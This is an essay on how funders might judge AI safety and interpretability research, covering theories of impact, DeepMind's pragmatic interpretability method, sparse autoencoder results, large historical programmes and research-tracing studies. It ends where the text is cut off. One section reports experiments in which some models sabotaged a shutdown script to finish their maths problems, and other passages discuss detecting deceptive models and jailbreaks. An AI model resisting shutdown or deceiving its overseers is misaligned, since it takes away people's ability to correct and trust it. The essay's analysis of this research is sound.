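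A track record is harder to fake than a story about future impact, but judging by it can lead people to dismiss slow work too early. Fifteen years after Ishino's group found the odd repeats in *E. coli*, researchers had only just named them CRISPR. But very few people worked on the repeats in those years, whereas interpretability was attracting a large share of new safety researchers. A poor record is a better reason to shrink a crowded field than to close a tiny one, and Hendrycks and Hiscott ask only that interpretability shrink.

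Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, suggest what such a record should contain. They would judge interpretability by whether its findings allow people to make concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Saliency maps would do badly by this standard and the Sonnet audit would do well. The standard is much easier to apply to finished work than to a proposal.

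### Five steps or ten routes

Suppose a project will reduce risk only if five things go right, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

An applicant can honestly call every step likely and still have a plan that fails five times out of six.

Now suppose a second project could help in any of ten ways. Each has only a 5% chance, and they are independent. The chance that at least one works is

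1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A critic could correctly call each of the ten routes a long shot and reject a project that is more than twice as likely to succeed as the first. Nanda seems to have had something like this in mind when commenting on the list later, and preferred to keep many theories in view rather than work back carefully from a single fragile one.

But the 40% holds only if the routes are independent, and Nanda had warned that some entries "overlap substantially". Developers can't audit a model, check it for deception or satisfy a regulator by these means unless researchers first build a tool that reveals what a capable model is doing. If nobody can build one, all these routes fail together. The table keeps each route's overall chance at 5% and varies how much the routes depend on one shared condition.

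| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (routes independent) | 5% | 40% |
| 25% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The ten routes in the bottom row are the same route described in ten ways. An applicant can easily lengthen a list by rewording the same hope, so a funder should find out what the entries have in common before counting them. Some entries on Nanda's list are distinct. One is that people who get used to understanding some models will notice how little they understand the others, which could happen without any tool for catching deception. Segerie's favourite use for interpretability was outreach, because students find the subject so attractive.

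The expected number of successful routes is one half in every row of the table. If each success brings its own benefit, correlation makes the outcome more variable without lowering the average benefit. Correlation does lower the average when one success would be enough, because successes tend to occur together and the extra ones add nothing.

Another of Segerie's objections to long lists is that a project with many aims is rarely the best way to achieve any of them. Someone who wants better regulation can work on it directly, and may have far more than a 5% chance of helping.

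Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a plan can also mislead. An applicant who lists ten steps at 70% each gets an overall chance of about 3%, while one who lists three gets 34%, even if both are describing the same plan. Each of the ten smaller steps should be more likely than each of the three large ones, but people don't always adjust their estimates enough. A funder who multiplies the numbers will then penalize the applicants who thought hardest about what could go wrong.

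Both calculations also leave out any route to impact that nobody has thought of. The 17% is the chance that one particular chain works, which may be well below the chance that the research helps in some way. If each project had another independent 20% chance of helping through unlisted routes, the totals would rise to 33% and 52%.

The possibility of unlisted routes to impact helps a funder choose between projects only if some projects have more of them than others. Ngo argues, in effect, that interpretability has more, because a principled understanding of deep learning could be useful in ways that a narrower result could not. That may well be right, but nobody can check it by inspecting a list. Totals based on the listed routes also omit any unlisted ways a project could do harm.

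Few written theories of impact are detailed enough for either calculation. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives each agenda's theory of change alongside a label for the general approach, some researchers' names, an estimate of staff and a list of outputs. The entry for pragmatic interpretability, the DeepMind team's kind of work, estimates 30 to 60 full-time staff and gives the theory in one sentence, with no probabilities and no indication of which step is most likely to fail. A reader can still compare the promise of detecting hidden goals with the listed outputs, which include the exercise with the planted goal.

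### Wentworth and the hardest part of the problem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth says that most safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He opens by comparing them to the drunk man in an old joke, who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

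Wentworth explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge the answer. He produces some small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and continues. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see his results, though how much his work helps humanity survive is much harder to measure.

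To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second give up. After three years, about 6 remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to about 15%, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. A third researcher, Carol, notices that sensor tampering could hide a problem completely, and wonders how anyone could solve that without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, flinches, and returns to an easier problem. She might then justify this by saying that the easier problem will be useful marginal progress, or that it will help make near-term AI safe enough to solve the harder one.

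Each of Carol's justifications is a theory of impact, and a reasonable funder might accept either. Asking for a plausible theory of impact therefore does little to stop the behaviour that worries Wentworth. It would be easier for Bob to supply one than for Alice, who could only say that she didn't know how to proceed.

Carol's justifications might be true. Wentworth says that the selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they are not, and links to other essays for the argument. If Shah is right that most progress is incremental, Bob is on the right track. The example of Alice and Bob therefore shows that visible output is a poor guide to importance, but not which of the two a funder should have supported.

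Even a funder who agrees with Wentworth has to tell Alice apart from someone who has simply achieved nothing. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in Wentworth's experience often see a way into the hard problems when others don't. This is one person's impression of people who were already interested in the theory. A funder could also ask Alice to write down why her attempts failed. In the story she understands this very well after a few months, and her explanation would help the next person who tries.

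### Ngo and Shimi on recognising an insight

*Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Richard Ngo, 2022) offers a more direct way to check whether a proposal deals with the hard part. Ngo argues that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners readily see it as the type of idea that would matter a great deal if true, even if they don't yet believe it. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily passes this test.

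Ngo wants people who propose alignment techniques to say which part solves the hard part of the problem, or admit that the proposal is meant for worlds where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Ngo had spent a long time looking for that part in the plan for eliciting latent knowledge. The plan seemed to need some way of matching a model's concepts to human ones, which Ngo considered extremely difficult. When Ngo asked Paul Christiano, one of the plan's originators, Christiano mainly replied that the matching might be easy, which exposed an assumption the whole plan might depend on.

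This is compatible with Ngo's later scepticism about theories of change, because a researcher can identify the surprising idea in a piece of work without knowing what anyone will use it for.

About two weeks before Ngo's post, Shimi (2022) argued in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that progress rarely begins with a clearly correct insight. Shimi says that Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets less well than Ptolemy's. Historians often judge the two about equally accurate, which supports the same point. The phrase "productive mistakes" comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's recollection that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Their joint conjecture later became the route to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi looked at seven alignment agendas and doubted that any would succeed as it stood, but wanted more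 work on all of them.

In a comment on Ngo's post, Shimi applied this to the test, predicting that almost any great solution had a crucial earlier step that didn't look like the right type of idea at the time. Ngo had offered Turing as a counterexample, since a listener could reasonably have wondered whether Turing's machines were deep or just a complicated mess. But Ngo had pictured the machines before Turing proved anything interesting with them, while judging Einstein and Darwin by their finished theories.

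Ngo disputed the point about Darwin, whose main insight came decades before the mature theory, but liked the idea of productive mistakes. Ngo suggested that people were perhaps failing to distinguish between claiming an insight that could solve alignment and admitting that they had made little progress and were following their best lead. Ngo would be pleased even if the post did no more than lead more people to admit this. Shimi agreed with that version.

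A funder can still demand candour without rejecting early work. "We don't know how to do this part yet" is an acceptable answer, and more useful than a polished theory of impact that hides the gap. But candour doesn't tell the funder which gaps are worth paying to work on, and even Shimi expects most odd ideas to be garbage.

### Large programmes with a stated destination

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, objected to Ngo's question itself. He wrote that alignment is engineering rather than science, because it is an attempt to make something. Engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, without any special insight, and it would have been a mistake to ask which component solved the hard problem.

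If Drexler is right, a detailed plan should work well for safety research, as it did for the Moon landing. Other large programmes with clear goals did worse.

| Programme | Destination | What people knew at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | An atomic bomb | How fission could release energy in a chain reaction | A successful test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961 | A person on the Moon and safely back by 1970 | The laws of motion, and how to put a person in orbit | A landing in July 1969 |
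| US war on cancer, 1971 | A cure for cancer | That some drugs worked on some cancers, but not which genes drive the disease | No general cure |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 | Computers that reason and understand ordinary language | How to write programs in formal logic | Fast machines with few users |

President Nixon compared the cancer effort to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But the US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The programme also expanded the budget for basic biology. In 1976 researchers showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the birds' cells, which helped to reveal how cancer starts. Drugs aimed at particular faulty genes followed, but decades later than the planners had hoped.

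The Fifth Generation project failed in a different way. Its engineers completed a difficult middle step in their end-state plan by building computers with hundreds of processors that drew logical inferences very quickly. The plan assumed that enough fast inference would lead to intelligent behaviour, but it didn't. Ordinary commercial computers were also improving so quickly that few people needed the special machines.

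People often explain the difference by saying that plans work once scientists know the underlying science. This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to decide after a plan succeeds that the science was ready, so a fair test has to use what people said beforehand. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium would make a bomb. The figure was far too low, but the principle was right. Before the cancer programme began, the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared it to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity. So at least some experts could tell these two cases apart in advance.

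The successful programmes still had large gaps in their science. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned for it. They recovered because a small group was already working on another design and the project was also pursuing a uranium bomb. Apollo's engineers had no full theory of the violent pressure waves that could destroy the main rocket engine. They set off small explosives inside running engines and altered the design until the flame steadied after each blast.

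Other programmes fit the explanation badly. Physicists knew which nuclear reactions power the Sun by the end of the 1930s, but seventy years of government fusion programmes produced no commercial power station. The last natural case of smallpox came only ten years after the eradication campaign was intensified in 1967. That campaign relied on vaccination, which doctors had practised since 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was.

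A few famous programmes can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a plan needs more than known science to succeed. The plans that worked started from something people could already do, such as vaccination, or from a calculation that the crucial step was possible, such as Frisch and Peierls's. Fusion researchers knew the reaction but could not predict how hot gas would behave in their machines.

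Safety research contains both situations. Anthropic can already change a model's behaviour by steering, so a funder can fairly ask an applicant for a step-by-step plan to use steering to improve audits. Nobody has a comparable demonstration, or even a rough calculation, showing how to reliably find deception in a model more capable than the people examining it. A detailed plan to list all of that model's features and eventually prove it honest is closer to the Fifth Generation project, because researchers could finish the list and still not know how to take the next step.

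## The case for fast empirical feedback

The Fifth Generation engineers spent about ten years on a plan whose central assumption was wrong. The DeepMind interpretability team wants researchers to find such mistakes within weeks. The method in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still starts with a theory of impact, but projects get more time if they pass tests on real models.

### From a distant goal to a two-week test

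The team recommends roughly these steps:

1. Choose a real goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is being able to detect deception in future AI systems.
2. Derive a proxy task. Nobody can study future systems yet, so researchers might try to catch a current model lying about whether it faked a test.
3. Spend a few days on the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering, or reading the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). Invent something new only if these fail.
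4. Set a time limit on open exploration before it begins. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working.
5. If the time runs out and there is still no proxy task, extend at most once, again with a fixed limit.

A proxy task is good enough if success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. The team doubts its own lie-detection example because it is hard to show that a current model is really lying. The team thinks a researcher could reasonably wait for clearer cases.

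Researchers can still invent new methods when their task is fixed. In one project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang had to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, and they couldn't change the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the activation directions for the unwanted concept during training.

The team favors fast empirical feedback partly because of its ten-year horizon. It also believes that research with feedback progresses faster per unit of effort, which would matter even if AGI were twenty years away.

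### Separate rules for exploration

Some projects start from curiosity and have no proxy task. The team allows this but asks researchers to begin in a *robustly useful setting*, one that looks valuable from several perspectives rather than under a single theory of impact. The setting should resemble future systems in important ways and be likely to produce interesting phenomena. Examples include models that reason at length before answering and deployed models that deceive their users.

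During the fixed period, researchers can follow their curiosity, though every few days they should ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a task that would validate what they think they have found. They can choose the task to fit the finding, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. But the evidence should not be stated only in terms of interpretability concepts. Showing that a direction in the activations changes how often a model blackmails someone is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to represent a concept.

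Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin took roughly this approach when they compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from. The two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

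The team does not count toy models or very small language models as robustly useful, because their quirks may not carry over to larger systems. Projects on them need a convincing goal and proxy task from the start. This stricter rule would probably have applied to the Othello network, yet the team cites that work as an example of what interpretability does well.

### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

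The team's main evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but after six months the team had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable, which it had hoped to find out.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried a practical task, detecting when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and gives a yes-or-no answer depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on one set of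 requests and tested them on others, including some with new jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its rules).

The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new requests. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fit those examples but did clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

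Linear probes also did worse on new requests when they read the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The autoencoder was apparently discarding information about harmful intent, which helped explain the failure. The reconstruction score had not revealed this loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the two lead authors, describes tests on 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked the best of several ordinary methods, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the result. The probes gave no consistent advantage, even with very few examples or many wrong labels. Combining information from every word of the text raised one version's win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers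 let an ordinary probe combine words too.

Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent check on the team's view. But the lead authors say they had badly wanted autoencoders to win.

A reader fairly objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to an ordinary probe. The tests used one layer of the model for every dataset, and some concepts may not appear there in a simple form. An ordinary probe then has an advantage over one limited to a few features, because it can combine many weak clues. Autoencoders can still help researchers find things they weren't looking for, and they helped the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting. The team kept using them for that purpose but made improving them a lower priority.

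In early 2024 the team could measure reconstruction error quickly and objectively, but it had no way to tell how useful a given score was. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders and found that better scores of this kind did not reliably bring better practical performance. One design, Matryoshka, was much better at keeping separate concepts apart, but a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it because it did slightly worse on the usual scores.

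### The models that resisted shutdown

The team's other main example took much less work. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems. The sabotage looked like a possible sign of a drive for self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a few problems, a message warned the model that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. The model had not yet submitted its answers, so complying meant leaving its task unfinished. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately.

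The researchers began by reading the model's chain of thought. Whenever it failed to comply with an instruction to accept a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. It seemed unsure which instruction took priority. The researchers changed the instructions to make the priority clear and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
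|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about accepting a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing it took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each version that had the clearer instructions.

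This result supports trying simple methods first, since the researchers never had to look inside the model. But besides being clearer, the new prompt told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs the model had apparently tried to comply by doing nothing. And 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Palisade later tried its own clarified prompts and still saw some resistance. It also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the DeepMind team's wording. A commenter argued that the models may well have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help them but given more weight to an explicit instruction, in which case clearer prompts would hide the reasoning without removing it. Google DeepMind concluded only that this setup provides little evidence of a survival drive, because the behaviour depends so much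 on wording. Learning that quickly was useful, but it doesn't settle whether more capable models will resist shutdown.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance, to show how easily this produces false results.

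*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites work in which probes and sparse autoencoders, as well as the saliency maps that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, gave plausible results on networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any mechanism that the results could explain.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, and r of them score at least as well as the real network, the chance of a result this good from random weights is estimated as

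p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the lowest possible value is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the check can be cheap.

They tried it on BERT, an older language model from Google, using 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real model told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Random layers scramble a text without erasing it, so a probe can probably still pick up traces of words like "awful". A different model passed the check when they used it to predict the location of named places, with its final layers clearly beating the randomised versions.

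These results support the case for empirical feedback, because a researcher who judges explanations by whether they look convincing could be fooled by an explanation of a random network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already warned that relying on intuition was causing "illusory progress". They recommended using intuition only as a starting point for falsifiable hypotheses.

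But a method can succeed at a practical task without showing much about what the network learned. A probe that sorts film reviews is equally useful whether the network computed the sentiment or merely passed the words along. Méloux and colleagues point out that a test of usefulness also needs a comparison, such as a randomised network. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

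### Shared tests in speech recognition and text retrieval

The best historical case for fast feedback comes from fields that gave everyone the same test. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that researchers on speech recognition kept building systems without gaining any solid knowledge. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, the groups it funded used the same recordings and a government laboratory, now called NIST, ran the tests. The main score was the word error rate:

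(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Researchers could now see which ideas worked in other people's systems as well as their own. Statistical methods trained on recordings beat systems built from hand-written rules about language. In the mid-1990s, the best published speech recognition systems had an error rate of about 43% on recorded telephone conversations. A Microsoft system reached 5.9% in 2016, about the same as professional transcribers. The test recordings changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement was clearly large.

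NIST did something similar for text search. In 1992 it began the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, with 28 research groups. Each group received the same documents and questions and returned a ranked list of documents for each question. NIST pooled the top results from all the groups, and assessors judged which documents were relevant. By 2003, 93 groups from 22 countries were taking part.

NIST says that the effectiveness of search systems roughly doubled in TREC's first six years. An economic study credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, and estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. The study's estimates depend on a guess about how search would have developed without TREC, and NIST both ran the programme and commissioned the study.

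Even a shared test didn't guarantee continued progress. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of papers that reported improvements on standard TREC collections and found little sign that retrieval had improved overall. Most papers had compared their methods with weak baselines, often worse than the median system originally entered at TREC. The autoencoder researchers nearly made the same mistake before they found stronger baselines.

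Speech and search researchers could also test their systems on the tasks they were built for, such as transcribing telephone calls. A safety researcher who wants to detect deception in a future system has to test on a current one, and can't check whether success will carry over. The history therefore strongly supports shared tests for work companies need to do now, such as detecting harmful requests, but offers weaker support for using them to judge research on systems that don't exist.

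### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every model that lies without admitting it.

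Random error causes trouble even if the test is fair on average. Suppose a researcher tries 100 designs and keeps the one with the highest score. If true quality and test error both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_E, the winner's expected true advantage is its apparent advantage multiplied by

σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

If the two spreads are both 1, the winner will appear about 3.5 units better than average but really be about 1.8 better. If the error is three times as large, the winner will appear 7.9 units better but really be about 0.8 better, so the apparent progress is larger even though the real gain is smaller.

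The autoencoder benchmarks had problems of both kinds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues had built because reconstruction scores were a poor guide. Chanin concluded that two of the six should not be used at all. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained. Most of the others were too noisy to separate similar designs. On nine versions of the measures, training the same four designs three times produced a different winner each time. The Matryoshka design had done well on the two rejected measures, but it also did well on others that fared better in the audit.

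The team responds to Goodhart's law by saying that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks and replace any that no longer track the goal. TREC shows that replacement can work. Filtering out spam didn't improve search in its older collections of news and web pages, but it did in a collection of a billion web pages introduced in 2009. Researchers who trusted the older collections would have dropped a method that search on the real web required.

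This remedy works only if somebody notices the drift. Search engine users could complain about spam, but nobody can yet report that a lie detector fails on a future model. A safety funder should therefore trust a rising score less than a search company would, and could pay a separate group to look for ways the score might mislead.

### Whether measurable work crowds out hard work

A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that understanding and measurable improvement can't coexist as goals for long. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach the results have to compete with simpler methods that ignore those internals. Projects then continue only if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. This resembles Wentworth's worry that visible results keep people on easy problems.

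Ngo raised a related concern in the comments on the DeepMind team's post. Stopping models from behaving differently when tested could be part of making them safer, but Ngo thought such work might drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Ngo wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

The team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. Researchers who think they understand why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the deception. One earlier paper claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone with access to the model can check.

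Testing predictions answers part of the objection, because an explanation can be judged on how accurate its predictions are, even if it doesn't beat a simpler tool at a practical job. But this works only once somebody has an explanation specific enough to predict something, and early-stage research may not have one yet.

The team also expects curiosity-driven research to attract too many people, because many researchers enjoy it most, so it thinks the next researcher should probably move towards pragmatism. The team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The advice could also become outdated if enough people follow it.

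### Ideas that need more than two weeks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a looser approach used by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The researchers pick an interesting question or behaviour and try many things until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

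One project in this style began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chat model plays. Christina Lu and colleagues spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. They needed this direction before they could measure anything, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks.

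A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended the search after four weeks, perhaps just before it succeeded. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has excellent judgement and is often among the first to study a new model, so there is usually something to find. The team doubts many of its readers are in that position. Nobody has published a count of the group's fruitless explorations, so it is hard to tell how much time the looser rules waste.

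Whether a short time limit makes sense depends on how soon good projects show a signal. Suppose one project in ten is good, and a good project has a 30% chance of showing a signal in any two-week period. After four weeks without a signal, the chance that a project is good has fallen from 10% to about 5%. A new project is then about twice as likely to show a signal in the next two weeks, so switching makes sense. But if good projects never show a signal before the third month, four weeks without one is no evidence of quality either way, and a four-week limit would end every good project.

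Neural networks took decades to mature, but encouraging results on smaller tasks gave their supporters feedback all along. People once mocked research on neural networks as a dead end, as Potts recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Their great public success came in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Researchers had popularised the training method it used in 1986. By 1989, neural networks could read handwritten digits, and banks were using them on cheques in the 1990s.

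The team also says its limit is less strict than it sounds. Researchers can treat it as a check-in date and may continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they choose to deliberately. They can also try a new approach to the same hard problem every two weeks. Work on new network designs needs longer periods because the experiments take longer. This flexibility makes the rule more reasonable but easier to evade, since an absorbed researcher nearly always has another idea. It would help to include someone from outside the project in the decision, as the team suggests.

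The most valuable discoveries could still come from work that no early test would have favoured. The team concedes that basic science may be more likely to produce very large successes, and that strict time limits may prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much basic science to support, but agree that some fraction of the field should do it.

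## What studies tracing successes backward found

The DeepMind team conceded that basic science may be more likely to produce very large successes, which is partly a claim about history. Since the 1960s, several groups have tested claims like this with *tracing studies*, which start from a successful technology and work back to the research behind it. One group attributed 0.3% of the important steps to research done with no use in mind, but another attributed about 70% to such research.

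### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight, the first large tracing study, from 1963 to 1967. It did so after a committee of the House of Representatives questioned how efficiently the department managed its research and what the country got for the money (Ratches, Chait and Lyons, 2013, *Some Recent Sensor-Related Army Critical Technology Events*).

*Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers, mostly Defense Department staff, looked for technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked, then traced it back through what they called events. An event began with a new idea and ended when somebody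 first showed that the idea worked. The teams recorded 710 events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. They considered only work done since the Second World War, a window of about 20 years.

Of the 710 events, 91% were advances in technology and 8.7% were applied science. Only two events, or 0.3%, were undirected science, meaning research to extend knowledge in general. Sherwin and Isenson, who ran the project, reported in their 1967 summary in *Science* that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events.

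They still expected undirected science to pay off, but over 50 years or more, and mostly after other people had condensed it into general theories, textbooks and university courses. An engineer who used Maxwell's equations to design a radar in 1955 was relying on undirected science, but Maxwell's work was far too old to count as an event. The final report adds that most of the people behind the events had science or engineering degrees, and that they used instruments other scientists had built out of curiosity.

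The teams also found that the developers of at least three systems had started work after being wrongly assured that all the necessary science and technology already existed. For one of these, the Lance missile, about 41% of the events happened after development had begun. The missile still reached the army because researchers filled the gaps as they appeared. A project can apparently succeed even when its theory of impact includes some wrong predictions, if there is money to work on the problems nobody predicted.

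The teams also found that many important scientific contributions came from people their field did not recognise as leading experts. When they looked into a sample of these cases, they found that other researchers had known about the approach and disagreed about its merit. The person pursuing it then left the group and found money elsewhere. These cases count against leaving funding to a single panel of experts, and the report recommends several sources of funding for every field.

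### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, commissioned a study that reached the opposite result. For *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology picked five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, and traced each back about 50 years.

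They also counted key events, but sorted them by whether the research served a practical mission. About 70% of the events were research with no such mission, and these tended to come early.

| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events that had already happened | Share of mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

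Five innovations are a small sample, and they were chosen by people who wanted to make a point about them. A different five could easily have given a different figure.

### Ten advances in heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, wanted better evidence than this. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had said it was time to "zero in on the targets" in medical research, and agencies began to spend more on contracts for specific results. In their 1974 progress report, *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, Comroe and Dripps admit to a strong personal conviction that basic research matters. But they thought its defenders, including those behind TRACES, had offered only anecdotes of their own choosing.

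Comroe and Dripps asked physicians and surgeons to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, counting only those that had directly helped patients. Open-heart surgery came first on almost every list. Comroe and Dripps then worked backwards from each advance to identify what people had to learn before each step was possible.

Open-heart surgery requires a machine to pump the blood and supply it with oxygen. John Gibbon spent many years developing one for this purpose, starting in 1934, the year pure heparin became available. Heparin stops blood from clotting, and without it even a perfect pump would have failed. Its discoverers were doing basic research on how blood clots. Surgeons also needed safe transfusions, which depended on Karl Landsteiner's discovery of blood groups during basic research in immunology. Comroe and Dripps listed 25 such bodies of knowledge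 for this operation. They traced one of them, the electrical recording of the heartbeat, back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

Comroe and Dripps published their results in 1976. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes how the pair identified 137 bodies of knowledge essential to the ten advances, examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as key. In 41% of the key articles, the researchers showed no interest in any human illness, apart from speculation at the end. Comroe and Dripps classified 62% of the work as basic research, which they defined as any attempt to find the mechanism behind an observed effect.

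| Type of work in the key articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Basic research with no clinical aim | 37% |
| Basic research with a clinical aim | 25% |
| Other clinical studies | 21% |
| Development and engineering | 15% |
| Reviews | 2% |

Two-fifths of the basic research therefore had a medical purpose, like the work that Stokes put in Pasteur's cell. This makes the 62% the wrong figure to cite as evidence for research done with no use in mind. The 41% is closer, but it depends on what scientists wrote in their articles, and a scientist who hoped to cure a disease might not have mentioned that aim in a paper about frog muscle.

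### Two attempts to check the result

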